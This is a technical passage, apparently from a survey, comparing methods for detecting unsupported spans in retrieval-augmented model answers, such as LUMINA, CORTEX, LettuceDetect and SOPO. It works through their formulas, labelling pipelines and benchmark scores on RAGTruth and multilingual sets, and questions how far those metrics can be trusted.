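Some methods call a model more than once. SelfCheckGPT (2023) collects several answers to the same question and checks whether they agree, on the theory that invented details will differ from one answer to the next. But agreement is weak evidence of grounding, because a model that misreads the passage about ultrasound scans may well misread it the same way every time.

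### Why a fluent error can be probable

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so a detector could flag low-probability tokens with little extra computation. The usual score is the negative log-likelihood, −log p, which is 0.69 for a token with a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for one with a probability of 0.01. The exponential of the average score over an answer is the answer's perplexity.

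This probability is a flawed signal because it measures how expected a word is, whatever the reason. In the ultrasound answer, "20" and "32" appear in the passage right beside the topic of 3D scans, so it is quite predictable that a model would copy them. Once it has written "between 20 and 32", the words "weeks of pregnancy" are almost certain to follow. Low probability, on the other hand, often reflects a free choice of wording. Even a perfectly grounded sentence might open in a dozen different ways, and a choice between "advise" and "recommend" divides the probability between two correct words.

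Furumai and colleagues tested this score on the question-answering part of RAGTruth. They used three open models to compute it for answers that other models had written. The AUROC was about 0.47 with each of the three, slightly worse than chance, so unsupported tokens were, if anything, a little more probable than supported ones.

The score works better for some models than for others. *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) used models to score their own RAGTruth answers by the perplexity of each whole answer. The AUROC was 0.45 for Llama-2-13B but 0.71 for Llama-3-8B. A related measure, based on how widely a model spreads its probability over alternatives, reached 0.70 to 0.77 across four models. These signals contain some information about errors, but how much depends on the model, and an operator needs labelled answers to find out.

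### Measuring the influence of the documents

A more promising signal is how much the model's predictions change when the documents are changed. For each token in an answer, LUMINA, the method of Yeh and colleagues, computes the model's next-token probabilities twice, once with the retrieved documents in the prompt and once with random ones. A large difference means the documents are influencing the choice of token, while a small one means the token probably comes from the model's stored knowledge.

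LUMINA compares the probabilities using embeddings, the model's vectors for the meaning of each possible token. With the similarity measure that Yeh and colleagues prefer, the formula reduces to E = ½‖m − m′‖², where m is the probability-weighted average of the embeddings (each scaled to length 1) with the real documents, and m′ is the same average with the random ones. Switching from "20" to "twenty" therefore increases E less than switching to an unrelated word.

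LUMINA also estimates how much stored knowledge goes into each token. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and one can read off a provisional prediction after each layer. If the final prediction emerges only in the late layers, LUMINA treats this as a sign that the model has been adding its own knowledge and gives the token a high internal score I. The token's hallucination score is λI − (1 − λ)E, with λ set to 0.5. The method requires a threshold but no training.

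Yeh and colleagues tested whether E and I measure what their names suggest. They predicted, for example, that E would be higher when a model has documents and that I would be higher when it has none. All four predictions held for all four models. However, the tests used more than 65,000 tokens, so even a slight difference would have passed, and the results are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

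A score that measures how much the passage influenced each token should be good at finding baseless additions, such as an invented happy hour, but may be poor at finding conflicts with the passage. In the ultrasound answer, the incorrect "20" depends on the passage as much as a correct "24" would, because the model used the passage but got the number wrong.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, trace influence by following each generated token's score backwards through the model's layers and dividing it among the earlier tokens that contributed to it. The method scores fragments that end at line breaks rather than individual tokens, and passes each fragment and its main sources to a small classifier. Unsupported fragments drew more on what the model had already written and less on the documents.

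### CORTEX step by step

Hu and colleagues' finding raises a problem for long answers, because a later sentence may rely on earlier text in the answer that was correctly taken from a document. CORTEX, the detector by Furumai and colleagues, has a component for this case.

CORTEX assumes that the assistant runs on a closed model whose internal workings are inaccessible. It therefore gives the finished answer to a second, open model, such as Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B. This model writes nothing. It reads the question, the documents and the answer in one pass, and then reads the question and answer again without the documents. From each pass CORTEX takes the hidden state of every answer token, which is the vector in the model's final layer, and subtracts one from the other:

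Δhᵢ = hᵢ(with documents) − hᵢ(without documents).

The answer is the same in both passes, so Δhᵢ isolates the change the documents cause. Furumai and colleagues expect grounded tokens to show strong and coherent changes and unsupported tokens to show weak or incoherent ones. Because Δhᵢ is a vector rather than a distance, a classifier can learn from its direction as well as its size. In principle, this could help with misused passages like the one about the scans.

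Next comes the correction for indirect support. Attention weights record how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one. CORTEX uses the weights αᵢⱼ from the pass with documents to average the changes in the earlier answer tokens, and subtracts this average from the token's own change:

cᵢ = Δhᵢ − Σⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ αᵢⱼ Δhⱼ.

Suppose a document gives the price of a scan as £80, and the answer reads "A scan costs £80, so two cost £160." For simplicity, we represent each change by a single invented number, 1.0 for "£80", which is in the document, and 0.3 for "£160", which isn't. If "£160" places 0.6 of its attention on "£80" and the other answer tokens contribute nothing, then c is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. Now suppose the answer also includes an invented booking fee of £95, whose change is also 0.3 but which attends to words that the documents barely affected, whose changes average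 0.1. Its c is 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2, so c distinguishes the two prices even though their Δh is the same.

A small neural network with two hidden layers takes Δhᵢ and cᵢ as input and outputs a raw score sᵢ between 0 and 1. It is trained on token labels, much like LettuceDetect, but the large open model stays unchanged.

The raw scores tend to jump up and down within a phrase, whereas annotators mark continuous runs, so CORTEX smooths the scores. It models each token as having a hidden label, unsupported (1) or supported (0), and assumes that neighbouring labels are the same with probability p_stay. Every possible sequence of labels gets a weight, which is high if the sequence fits the raw scores and rarely changes label. A token's smoothed score is the share of the total weight that comes from sequences where its label is 1.

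An answer of 200 tokens has 2²⁰⁰ such sequences, far too many to list, but the forward–backward algorithm obtains the same result in two sweeps. Writing p for p_stay, the forward sweep starts with F₁(1) = ½s₁ and F₁(0) = ½(1 − s₁) and continues with

Fᵢ(1) = sᵢ [p Fᵢ₋₁(1) + (1 − p) Fᵢ₋₁(0)],

Fᵢ(0) = (1 − sᵢ) [p Fᵢ₋₁(0) + (1 − p) Fᵢ₋₁(1)].

The backward sweep starts with B = 1 at the last token and collects the evidence from the tokens that follow:

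Bᵢ(1) = p sᵢ₊₁ Bᵢ₊₁(1) + (1 − p)(1 − sᵢ₊₁) Bᵢ₊₁(0),

Bᵢ(0) = p (1 − sᵢ₊₁) Bᵢ₊₁(0) + (1 − p) sᵢ₊₁ Bᵢ₊₁(1).

The smoothed score is Fᵢ(1)Bᵢ(1) divided by the sum of Fᵢ(1)Bᵢ(1) and Fᵢ(0)Bᵢ(0). The table shows this calculation for three tokens with raw scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9 and a p_stay of 0.9.

| Token | Raw score | F(1) | F(0) | B(1) | B(0) | Smoothed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.450 | 0.050 | 0.306 | 0.130 | 0.95 |
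| 2 | 0.4 | 0.164 | 0.054 | 0.820 | 0.180 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.138 | 0.007 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the raw scores would give two separate one-token spans. Smoothing raises the middle token from 0.4 to 0.93, so the detector marks one continuous span. The backward sweep also helps because the open model processes text from left to right, so it processes "20 and 32" without access to the rest of the sentence. If the later words "for the best pictures" get high scores, the sweep can raise the scores of "20 and 32".

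The same mechanism can erase a short error. For token-level detection, Furumai and colleagues set p_stay to 0.993, which turns raw scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 into a score of only 0.11 for the middle token. A single wrong digit in a dose could therefore go unflagged even though the classifier was confident about it. A p_stay of 0.993 also implies that runs of supported and unsupported text both average about 143 tokens. That is plausible for supported text, but unsupported runs in RAGTruth average only about ten words by Itkin's count. Furumai and colleagues call their assumption deliberately simple and acknowledge that smoothing can merge separate errors into one broad span. A separate probability of staying in each state would fit the data better.

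### What the parts of CORTEX contribute

Furumai and colleagues added the components one at a time to measure the effect of each. They used Qwen3-8B as the open model and only the question-answering part of RAGTruth.

| Components | Token-level AP | Token-level AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Δh only | 0.473 | 0.907 |
| Δh and c | 0.534 | 0.916 |
| Δh, c and smoothing | 0.594 | 0.937 |

The correction for indirect support and the smoothing each add about 0.06 to CORTEX's AP. The smoothing also improves other methods. When Furumai and colleagues applied it to SAPLMA, an older method that trains a classifier on hidden states from a single pass with the documents, AP rose from 0.418 to 0.508. It also raised the AP of RAGLens, which extracts selected features from a single pass, from 0.458 to 0.507.

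With smoothing for all, the fair comparison is therefore 0.594 against about 0.51, which is still a clear lead. Without smoothing, Δh alone scores 0.473, only slightly ahead of RAGLens at 0.458. Reading the answer twice therefore seems to help mainly in combination with the attention-based correction, at least for this one model and task. The ablation doesn't separate conflicts from baseless additions, which dominate the question-answering data, so it can't show whether CORTEX detects misused passages.

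Furumai and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, CORTEX is the first token-level detection method designed specifically for RAG. This is hard to accept as worded, because LettuceDetect has classified individual answer tokens against retrieved documents since early 2025. *Luna*, from 2024, was trained on question-answering examples with retrieved text, and Kovács and Recski describe it as checking answers by sentence or by token. LUMINA defined a score for each token in 2025 but evaluated only whole answers.

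It may well be right to claim, more narrowly, that CORTEX is the first method to train a token classifier on the difference between hidden states with and without documents. The omission also matters in practice, because all five methods that Furumai and colleagues compare with CORTEX use probabilities or internal states. Their experiments therefore don't show whether CORTEX beats a plain encoder trained on the same labels, the comparison that someone choosing a detector would most want.

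### What each method needs

| Method | Labelled training data | Access needed | Longest input | Work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder (LettuceDetect) | Marked spans | Text only | 4,096 tokens | One pass through a model of 0.15 or 0.4 billion parameters |
| Fine-tuned generator (LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B) | Marked spans | Text only | 32,768 tokens | One pass through 2 billion parameters, then writing the list |
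| Prompted judge | None, or a few examples | Text only | Depends on the judge | One or more calls to a large model |
| Token probability | None | Probabilities from the assistant's model or a substitute | Depends on the model | One pass, or none if the assistant's model already supplies them |
| LUMINA | None | Probabilities and all layers of an open model | Depends on the model | Two passes, with real and random documents |
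| CORTEX | Marked spans | Hidden states and attention weights of an open model | Depends on the model | Two passes through 7 or 8 billion parameters, then a small classifier |

The methods in the table that need no training labels still need some labels to set a threshold. Tuning a threshold takes far fewer labeled examples than training a model, but without any labeled examples, an operator can't tell how many correct passages a given threshold would flag.

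Methods that read internal states can still work with a closed assistant by using an open model as a substitute, as CORTEX does by design. Yeh and colleagues tested LUMINA with different pairs of writing and detecting models and found that the two didn't always need to match. In one case, Llama-2-7B did as well on Llama-3-8B's answers as Llama-3-8B itself. The substitute's quality still matters because it has to understand the answer and the documents.

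If the retrieved documents exceed a detector's input limit, some of the text has to be cut, and the detector will then wrongly flag statements whose support was in the missing part. LettuceDetect's limit of 4,096 tokens is ample for RAGTruth, but an assistant that fetches twenty pages of a manual would exceed it. The software can split the documents and check the answer against each piece, but then it has to combine the results, and a claim that rests on two pieces may look unsupported by either.

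### Where the training labels come from

Most of these detectors need labels, which are scarce. Human annotation, as in RAGTruth, records errors that models actually made, as judged by people who read the sources. It is also expensive and becomes outdated. RAGTruth's answers, for example, come from 2023 models. Furumai and colleagues knew of no other public RAG collection with human labels fine enough for token-level evaluation.

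Synthetic errors cost much less. To make its 74,285 new examples, *Beyond Document Grounding* started from correct answers and had a language model propose small changes, giving the original and altered text for each. Software then made the replacements and recorded the exact character position of each error. In the call `torch.cuda.set_active_device(gpu)`, for example, the label covers only the invented name `set_active_device`. The pipeline discarded a change if the original text occurred more than once, if the altered part was too long, or if the invented name already appeared in the source. It kept about half of the attempted changes to code.

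Correct answers also caused problems, because correct code may call a function defined outside the excerpt the detector receives, and the detector can't distinguish that function from an invented one. The team had to look up the missing definitions and add them to the documents. Otherwise, the label "supported" would have trained the detector to accept names with no definition in its input.

The drawback of this approach is that a model makes the errors on request. About half of the new examples contain an error, which is short and surrounded by correct text, but a real assistant's mistakes can spread over a paragraph or follow from one another. Min and colleagues criticise artificial errors for this reason and prefer to label natural answers automatically.

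Automatic labelling uses a strong language model instead of a human annotator. GPT-4 produced Luna's training labels. ZaandaTeika's *raghal-modernbert-large-en-v1* describes a more recent example, an encoder called RAGHal. For its training data, the open model gpt-oss-120b marked unsupported spans in RAGTruth's training answers, then reviewed them with a stricter prompt that let it only remove marks. For summaries, an inference model also removed the marks from any span that followed from the source.

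RAGHal and the larger LettuceDetect use the same base model and the same training answers, so comparing them comes close to a direct comparison of label sources. Tested against human labels, RAGHal has a span F1 of 55.1%, compared with 58.9% for LettuceDetect. Training on automatic labels therefore appears to lower span F1 by about four points. The true gap may be wider, because ZaandaTeika used the test set to decide when to stop training RAGHal, which tends to inflate the score.

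Reinforcement learning can train a detector with even less supervision. In *Hallucination Self-Play*, a small model writes deliberately false answers and the detector learns to recognise them. The small model can't reliably mark where its own errors are, so the detector's reward depends only on whether its overall verdict is correct. This removes the need for span labels, but the detector is not directly rewarded for finding which words are false.

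The most elaborate labelling pipeline is TokenHD, by Min and colleagues. They built it for mathematics and later added code, but most of its steps would carry over to retrieval:

1. GPT-4o-mini writes two answers to each problem.
2. Four other models, the critics, quote the fragments that they consider wrong, and each critic does so repeatedly.
3. Another model corrects quotations that don't match the answer exactly, in up to three rounds. This raises the share of matching fragments from 64% to 98%.
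4. Software labels every token that overlaps a quoted fragment with 1 and all others with 0, and averages the labels over each critic's attempts. A token that a critic quotes in half of its attempts gets 0.5.
5. The pipeline combines the critics in a weighted average and discards doubtful examples, such as answers with a wrong final result in which no critic found an error.

The weights matter because critics differ in quality. Suppose that the four averages for a token are 0, 0, 0.25 and 1, and that the last critic is by far the best. A plain average gives 0.31, so a threshold of 0.5 misses the error. Weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 give 0.65, which is above the threshold. TokenHD learns its weights by minimising the squared difference from reference labels on a small validation set. In a test with all four critics, learned weights raised the labels' F1 from 60% to 78%. Two stronger models,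 GPT-5 and o3, produced the reference labels for evaluation, although human raters, with help from another model, rated those labels highly.

The pipeline can detect that the critics missed an error in a math solution because the problem's final answer is known, but this step doesn't transfer easily to retrieval. Without a known answer to a question about a company's refund policy, errors that every critic overlooks would enter the training data as supported text.

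The detector trained on these labels is a Qwen3 language model with a scoring layer on top. It outputs a number for each token directly, as an encoder does. Because unsupported tokens are rare, Min and colleagues give them extra weight in the loss. They weight each unsupported token by the share of tokens that are supported, and each supported token by the share that are unsupported. With 5.6% of tokens unsupported, as in RAGTruth, an unsupported token would count about 17 times as much as a supported one. CORTEX uses the same ratio.

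Such weighting multiplies the odds implied by a score by 17, so a well-trained detector would give a score of 0.5 to a token whose real chance of being unsupported is 5.6%, and about 0.8 to one whose real chance is 20%. RAGHal's training used no such weights. A threshold of 0.5 therefore flags tokens at a much lower real chance in a weighted detector than in RAGHal, and an operator who switches between them has to reset the threshold.

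## How accurate are detectors on published tests?

SOPO, a detector from October 2026, has the best overall scores on RAGTruth in the table below, with an F1 of 85% for whole answers and 63% for the exact unsupported characters. It marks about 60% of the characters that the annotators marked, and a third of the characters it marks are ones they did not. All values are percentages, and a dash means the sources give no score.

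| Published | Detector | Answer-level F1 | Span F1 | Span precision | Span recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4-turbo, prompted | 63.4 | 28.3 | 18.4 | 60.9 |
| 2024 | Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | 78.7 | 52.7 | 55.6 | 50.2 |
| 2024 | RAG-HAT | 83.9 | – | – | – |
| 2025 | LettuceDetect-large | 79.2 | 58.9 | 64.9 | 54.0 |
| 2025 | RL4HS (14 billion parameters) | – | 58.3 | 60.5 | 56.3 |
| July 2026 | LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B | 81.8 | 57.4 | 60.1 | 54.8 |
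| October 2026 | GPT-5, prompted | – | 42.9 | 30.7 | 71.1 |
| October 2026 | o3, prompted | – | 51.8 | 43.8 | 63.2 |
| October 2026 | SOPO | 84.8 | 63.3 | 67.3 | 59.8 |

Niu and colleagues measured the first two detectors. Kovács and Recski report the scores for LettuceDetect-large and RAG-HAT, a Llama-3-8B model that Song and colleagues fine-tuned in 2024 to detect and describe hallucinations. *Beyond Document Grounding* reports the score for LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B. Dong and colleagues report the rest, and they took the RL4HS figures from the paper that introduced it.

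In the whole corpus, 43.1% of answers contain a marked span, so a detector that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 60%, or less on the test answers, which appear to contain somewhat fewer errors. GPT-4-turbo's 63.4% was therefore a poor result. For spans, flagging every word gives an F1 of about 11%, and Niu and colleagues got only 12.8% from GPT-3.5-turbo.

The best answer-level score has risen only from 83.9% to 84.8% since 2024, a gap that could easily be chance. With roughly 1,000 faulty answers in the test set, SOPO's answer-level recall of 81.9% has a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way. The margin is probably larger because six answers share each set of sources. Span F1 has improved more clearly, from 52.7% to 63.3%.

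Dong and colleagues' control models suggest that reinforcement learning mainly helps SOPO locate errors. A version with supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning scored 84.7% by answer and 58.7% by span. Adding reinforcement learning raised the span score by nearly five points but the answer score hardly at all.

Dong and colleagues also point out that SOPO, with 4 billion parameters, beats GPT-5, which is true of span F1. GPT-5 found more of the marked text (71% against 60%) but scored lower because it also flagged far too much unmarked text. The older o3 outscored GPT-5 too, which is hard to explain if the score mainly reflects general ability. Both general models date from 2025, so the comparison doesn't show how those of late 2026 would do.

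### What a span score rewards

The table gives character-overlap scores for five possible flags on the ultrasound answer. The marked phrase is "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures".

| Flagged text | Characters | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "20 and 32" | 9 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| "between 20 and 32 weeks" | 23 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| The marked phrase | 58 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
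| The whole sentence | 103 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| "schedule the appointment" | 24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Highlighting the whole sentence, including the harmless advice to schedule an appointment, scores 0.72, while highlighting only the wrong numbers scores 0.27. A span F1 of 63% therefore doesn't, on its own, show whether the lost points come from missed errors, false alarms or disagreement about boundaries.

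Annotators also disagree about where hallucinated spans begin and end. Niu and colleagues report consistency between their two annotators of 91.8% for whole answers and 78.8% for spans. A detector that matched one careful annotator would therefore lose points when scored against another's labels. They don't define the rate closely enough, however, to treat 78.8% as a ceiling on F1.

When counts are pooled over a test set, long spans also outweigh short ones. Suppose one answer contains an invented sentence of 100 characters and another has a single wrong digit in a drug dose. A detector that finds the sentence but misses the digit has a recall of 100/101, or 99%, even though the operator of a medical assistant would care more about the wrong dose.

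Some papers replace F1 with intersection over union (IoU), the overlap divided by all the characters that either the detector or the annotators marked. For "20 and 32" it is 9/58, or 0.16. The method of averaging affects the score more than the choice of formula. The model card *lettucedect-v2-qwen-2b* reports a span F1 of 0.574 and an IoU of 0.765 for LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B on the same RAGTruth answers. If both were computed from counts pooled across all answers, that F1 would correspond to an IoU of only 0.40. The card's IoU is instead a mean over answers, and presumably each grounded answer that the detector leaves unmarked counts as 1. An operator who saw only the 0.765 would think the detector locates errors far better than it does.

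Papers can report the same metric but calculate it differently. RAGTruth's published code had no span scorer, so Kovács and Recski wrote their own. *Beyond Document Grounding* warns that its comparison mixes published numbers with its own measurements. So a gap of a point or two between papers is weak evidence that one detector is better.

### Differences between tasks and types of error

The overall scores mostly reflect one task, writing descriptions of businesses from structured records, which accounts for 56% of the faulty answers in RAGTruth and 65% of the marked spans. Few retrieval-augmented assistants do this task often. In each cell below, the first figure is the answer-level F1 and the second is the span F1.

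| Detector | Questions | Business descriptions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned (2024) | 68.2 / 58.2 | 88.1 / 53.5 | 59.1 / 38.8 |
| RAG-HAT (2024) | 74.8 / – | 91.6 / – | 67.6 / – |
| LettuceDetect-large (2025) | 70.2 / 64.4 | 88.5 / 60.0 | 59.7 / 44.6 |
| RL4HS, 14 billion (2025) | – / 54.8 | – / 62.6 | – / 57.6 |
| SOPO (2026) | 72.7 / 63.9 | 92.0 / 66.0 | 71.9 / 55.7 |

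SOPO's lead over LettuceDetect-large comes from the business descriptions and the summaries. On question answering, the task most like a typical assistant's, LettuceDetect-large leads SOPO by half a point when scored by span, and RAG-HAT leads SOPO by two points when scored by answer. On this task, SOPO misses about a third of the faulty answers (its recall is 67.5%), and about a fifth of the answers it flags are not faulty.

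Answer-level scores on business descriptions are high partly because errors are common in them. In the corpus, 68.6% of the descriptions contain an error, so flagging all of them would give an F1 of 81%. Recall is low on summaries, where SOPO marks 46% of the unsupported characters and LettuceDetect-large marks 35%, although 60% to 70% of what each marks is correct.

Grounded in Context, an answer-level detector, has the opposite profile. Dong and colleagues list it at 90.1% on questions and 86.2% on summaries, far above every other detector, but at only 72.2% on business descriptions. Its overall F1 of 83.1% is not comparable with SOPO's 84.8%, because its overall precision and recall are plain averages of the three tasks, while SOPO's are calculated from all the answers pooled. If the three tasks counted equally for SOPO too, SOPO's F1 would be about 79%. The Grounded in Context scores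 on questions would matter a great deal to an operator if someone reproduced them on the same answers. Until then it would be unwise to rely on them, because they are so far above the other detectors' scores.

Detectors also find some kinds of error more easily than others. Niu and colleagues computed recall for each of the four types in RAGTruth and found it higher for evident conflicts and evident baseless additions than for subtle ones. They could report only recall by type, because their detectors didn't label the type of each error and false flags therefore couldn't be assigned to one. Those detectors date from 2024, and Kovács and Recski don't break down their results by type.

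A detector could improve its overall F1 by catching more invented restaurant features while still missing subtle errors, such as "disqualified" in place of "disparaging". A hurried reader is also least likely to notice these subtle errors unaided.

### Why AUROC looks so good

Furumai and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.937 for CORTEX on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, but an average precision (AP) of only 0.594. Both figures are computed from the same token scores, and they differ because only about 5% of the tokens are unsupported, judging by the AP of 0.05 that a near-random baseline gets.

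AUROC does not depend on the ratio of supported to unsupported tokens. An AUROC of 0.937 means that an unsupported token ranks, on average, above 93.7% of supported tokens. If 50 of 1,000 tokens are unsupported, each one ranks below about 60 of the 950 supported tokens on average, which is more than the number of unsupported tokens. If 500 of the 1,000 were unsupported, the same AUROC would put only about 32 supported tokens above each one on average.

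AP reflects those false alarms because each supported token near the top of the list lowers precision. CORTEX's AP of 0.594 is still about twelve times the near-random level, so CORTEX ranks many errors at or near the top but leaves others far down. Its lead over older methods is also much clearer in AP than in AUROC. With the same open model, SAPLMA has an AUROC of 0.882 but an AP of only 0.418.

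AUROC and AP can rank two methods in opposite orders. Furumai and colleagues tested LLM-Check and ICR Probe, which both use a model's internal states. LLM-Check had the better AUROC (0.648 against 0.507), but ICR Probe had the better AP (0.246 against 0.095). Since ICR Probe's AUROC was close to chance, it must have ranked some errors near the top and many others near the bottom. Someone who could check only a few flags a day would still prefer ICR Probe.

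AP rises with prevalence, so scores on different datasets aren't directly comparable. On HalluRAG, a second collection, CORTEX reaches an AP of 0.769 with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.569 on RAGTruth. But HalluRAG's labels cover whole sentences and a much larger share of its tokens is unsupported, so even the near-random baseline gets 0.265. CORTEX's AP is about three times the baseline's on HalluRAG, compared with about twelve times on RAGTruth.

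These results don't show whether CORTEX or LettuceDetect is more accurate. LettuceDetect-large's span F1 of 58.9% is calculated over characters from three tasks, while CORTEX's AP is calculated over tokens from one. On questions alone, LettuceDetect-large's F1 is 64.4%, but F1 describes a single threshold and AP averages over all thresholds. A precision-recall curve with CORTEX's AP of 0.594 could pass above or below LettuceDetect's point. LettuceDetect outputs a probability for every token, so anyone could compare the two directly by computing its AP on the 900 test answers that Furumai and colleagues used.

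Other papers use different subsets. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* leaves out the business descriptions because their source records are not ordinary prose, so its overall scores also can't be compared directly with SOPO's.

### Results in other languages

RAGTruth is entirely in English. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) introduced PsiloQA, a dataset built from Wikipedia passages in 14 languages. GPT-4o wrote questions and reference answers from the passages, and 24 language models answered the questions without seeing the passages. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the passage and the reference answer and marked the words that disagreed. The test set has 2,897 answers.

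In PsiloQA, the detector sees the source passage, but the models that wrote the answers did not. Their errors therefore come from faulty memory, whereas a retrieval-augmented assistant may also misread a document it was given. This makes PsiloQA better evidence of whether a detector works in Finnish or Arabic than of how well it would catch an assistant's mistakes.

Rykov and colleagues also tested detectors on Mu-SHROOM, a collection from a 2025 shared task in which people marked errors in the answers of 38 models. Its test set has 1,902 answers, also in 14 languages. The table gives IoU for seven of those languages. Token probability is the simple score from the model that wrote the answer. mmBERT is a multilingual encoder that Rykov and colleagues trained on PsiloQA in the same way as LettuceDetect.

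| Language | Token probability, PsiloQA | mmBERT, PsiloQA | LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B, PsiloQA | mmBERT, Mu-SHROOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.457 | 0.707 | 0.724 | 0.580 |
| Italian | 0.316 | 0.666 | 0.724 | 0.726 |
| Farsi | 0.221 | 0.766 | 0.789 | 0.690 |
| Arabic | 0.357 | 0.581 | 0.606 | 0.659 |
| Chinese | 0.284 | 0.616 | 0.650 | 0.382 |
| Czech | 0.337 | 0.488 | 0.604 | 0.421 |
| Basque | 0.330 | 0.503 | 0.569 | 0.482 |

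The scores in the token-probability column are probably close to what a detector would get by flagging every token. In English, Czech, Finnish and Hindi, three different uncertainty scores have the same IoU to two decimal places of a percentage, most likely because the threshold tuned for IoU ended up marking the whole answer. Flagging everything does fairly well on PsiloQA because its answers are often short and largely wrong. In English it beats the smaller LettuceDetect model from 2025, which was trained on RAGTruth and gets 0.433.

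In *Beyond Document Grounding*, LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B has the highest IoU on PsiloQA, averaging 0.689 over the 14 languages, compared with 0.623 for mmBERT. But the 0.689 weights every answer equally, and more than a third of the answers are in English, while the 0.623 weights every language equally. When averaged by language, LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B scores 0.674, so its lead is five points instead of nearly seven. According to LettuceDetect's model card, such comparisons are also only indicative because the scoring protocols may differ.

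The English scores may be near the limit of what PsiloQA can measure. Three people re-marked 100 of its English test answers, and their combined marks had an IoU of 0.710 with GPT-4o's. The average IoU between pairs of these people was 0.768. LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B, at 0.724, matches GPT-4o's labels about as closely as the people did, and its training data included labels from the same pipeline. Higher scores on this test could mean either better detection or better imitation of GPT-4o, with no way to determine which from the scores alone.

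The model card reports an answer-level F1 of 0.966 on PsiloQA, which is also less impressive than it looks. About 80% of the answers in the whole collection contain an error, so flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.89. The lowest score for any language is 0.890, for Basque.

Mu-SHROOM is a more independent test than PsiloQA because humans labeled it. mmBERT's mean IoU over the 14 languages falls from 0.623 on PsiloQA to 0.572 on Mu-SHROOM. The score drops by 23 points in Chinese but rises in Arabic and Italian. Most languages have only 100 to 150 answers in each test set, so the ranking of languages is rough.

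Training one model on all the languages generally worked better than training a separate model for each. In Arabic, the IoU on PsiloQA rose from 0.457 to 0.581. In English, it fell from 0.721 to 0.707, which seems a small loss for an operator who serves several countries.

The training set made a larger difference. On the English part of Mu-SHROOM, mmBERT reached an IoU of 0.585 after training on PsiloQA's English data and 0.403 after training on RAGTruth's question-answering data. As Rykov and colleagues acknowledge, size may explain much of the gap, since PsiloQA has nearly 23,000 English examples and RAGTruth has about 5,000 question-answering examples for training. PsiloQA's answers also come from the same models as Mu-SHROOM's, which would help a detector trained on them.

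### TokenHD and errors of reasoning

Min and colleagues instead test TokenHD mainly on mathematical solutions written without retrieved documents, where an error is a false step or a wrong intermediate result. The table gives two percentages for Math-500, a set of competition-style problems: the token-level F1 on faulty solutions and the share of tokens left unflagged in correct ones.

| Detector | F1 on faulty solutions | Unflagged in correct solutions |
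|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained for the task | 9.9 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained for the task | 49.5 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 46.6 | 98.6 |
| o4-mini, prompted | 71.4 | 99.9 |
| TokenHD, 0.6 billion parameters | 63.6 | 94.8 |
| TokenHD, 8 billion parameters | 64.6 | 98.7 |

As on RAGTruth, a small model trained to mark errors beats some much larger models that are only prompted, though not o4-mini, which does better on both measures.

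Min and colleagues write that detection improves consistently with model size, but on these problems the F1 rises by only one point from the smallest TokenHD to the largest. False alarms improve more, with the 0.6-billion-parameter model flagging 5.2% of the tokens in correct solutions and the 8-billion-parameter model flagging 1.3%. Most tokens in a working assistant's answers are presumably correct, so the drop in false alarms may matter more to users than the extra point of F1.

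The score also depends on which model wrote the solutions. TokenHD was trained on solutions by GPT-4o-mini, and the 8-billion-parameter detector's F1 fell from 64.6% on that model's solutions to 41.4% on Gemini-2.0-Flash's solutions to the same problems. Adding Gemini's mathematical solutions and code examples from both models to the training data raised the F1 on Gemini's solutions only to 42.5%. On programming problems from the CodeElo set, the same additions raised the F1 from 49.4% to 73.6% for GPT-4o-mini's answers and from 22.4% to 68.2% for Gemini's. Part of that gain came from flagging more tokens, because the share of tokens left unflagged in correct answers fell by about four points in both cases.

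## Do test scores hold for a live assistant?

A published score measures a detector on one set of answers against one set of labels. A live assistant works with other documents, usually runs on a newer model and may answer in another language. The labels are also less complete than they first appeared. LettuceDetect's span F1 on RAGTruth's test answers drops from 59% to 42% with newer labels, and on computer code it is 17%.

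### Errors that both annotators missed

Niu and colleagues' two annotators agreed on 91.8% of RAGTruth's answers and 78.8% of its spans, but this doesn't prove the labels are correct, because both annotators can miss the same error.

In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 2,675 of the test answers for such errors. A language model first judged every answer, and its verdicts differed from the original labels on 1,546 (58%). Two of the researchers independently reviewed each of these and settled nearly all their disagreements by discussion. They kept the original labels for the other 1,129 answers after checking 70 and finding at most one mistake.

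The new labels, called RAGTruth-Enhance, include 3,540 spans that the original annotators had not marked. Of the answers with added spans, 676 had none in the original labels. Yu and colleagues count 1.68 times as many faulty answers as before, which works out to roughly 62% of the test answers instead of 37%. They sort the added spans into four recurring types and a group for the rest.

| Type of added span | Number | Example |
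|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | 1,367 (39%) | The source calls a country the easiest place from which to enter another, and the answer calls it "a common route" |
| Numerical or logical inconsistency | 900 (25%) | An illness affected 100 people, of whom 95 were passengers and 5 were crew, and the answer has "100 passengers and 5 crew" |
| Inference stated as fact | 621 (18%) | The source discusses what a fraternity would have to prove to sue a magazine, and the answer asserts that it cannot prove financial harm |
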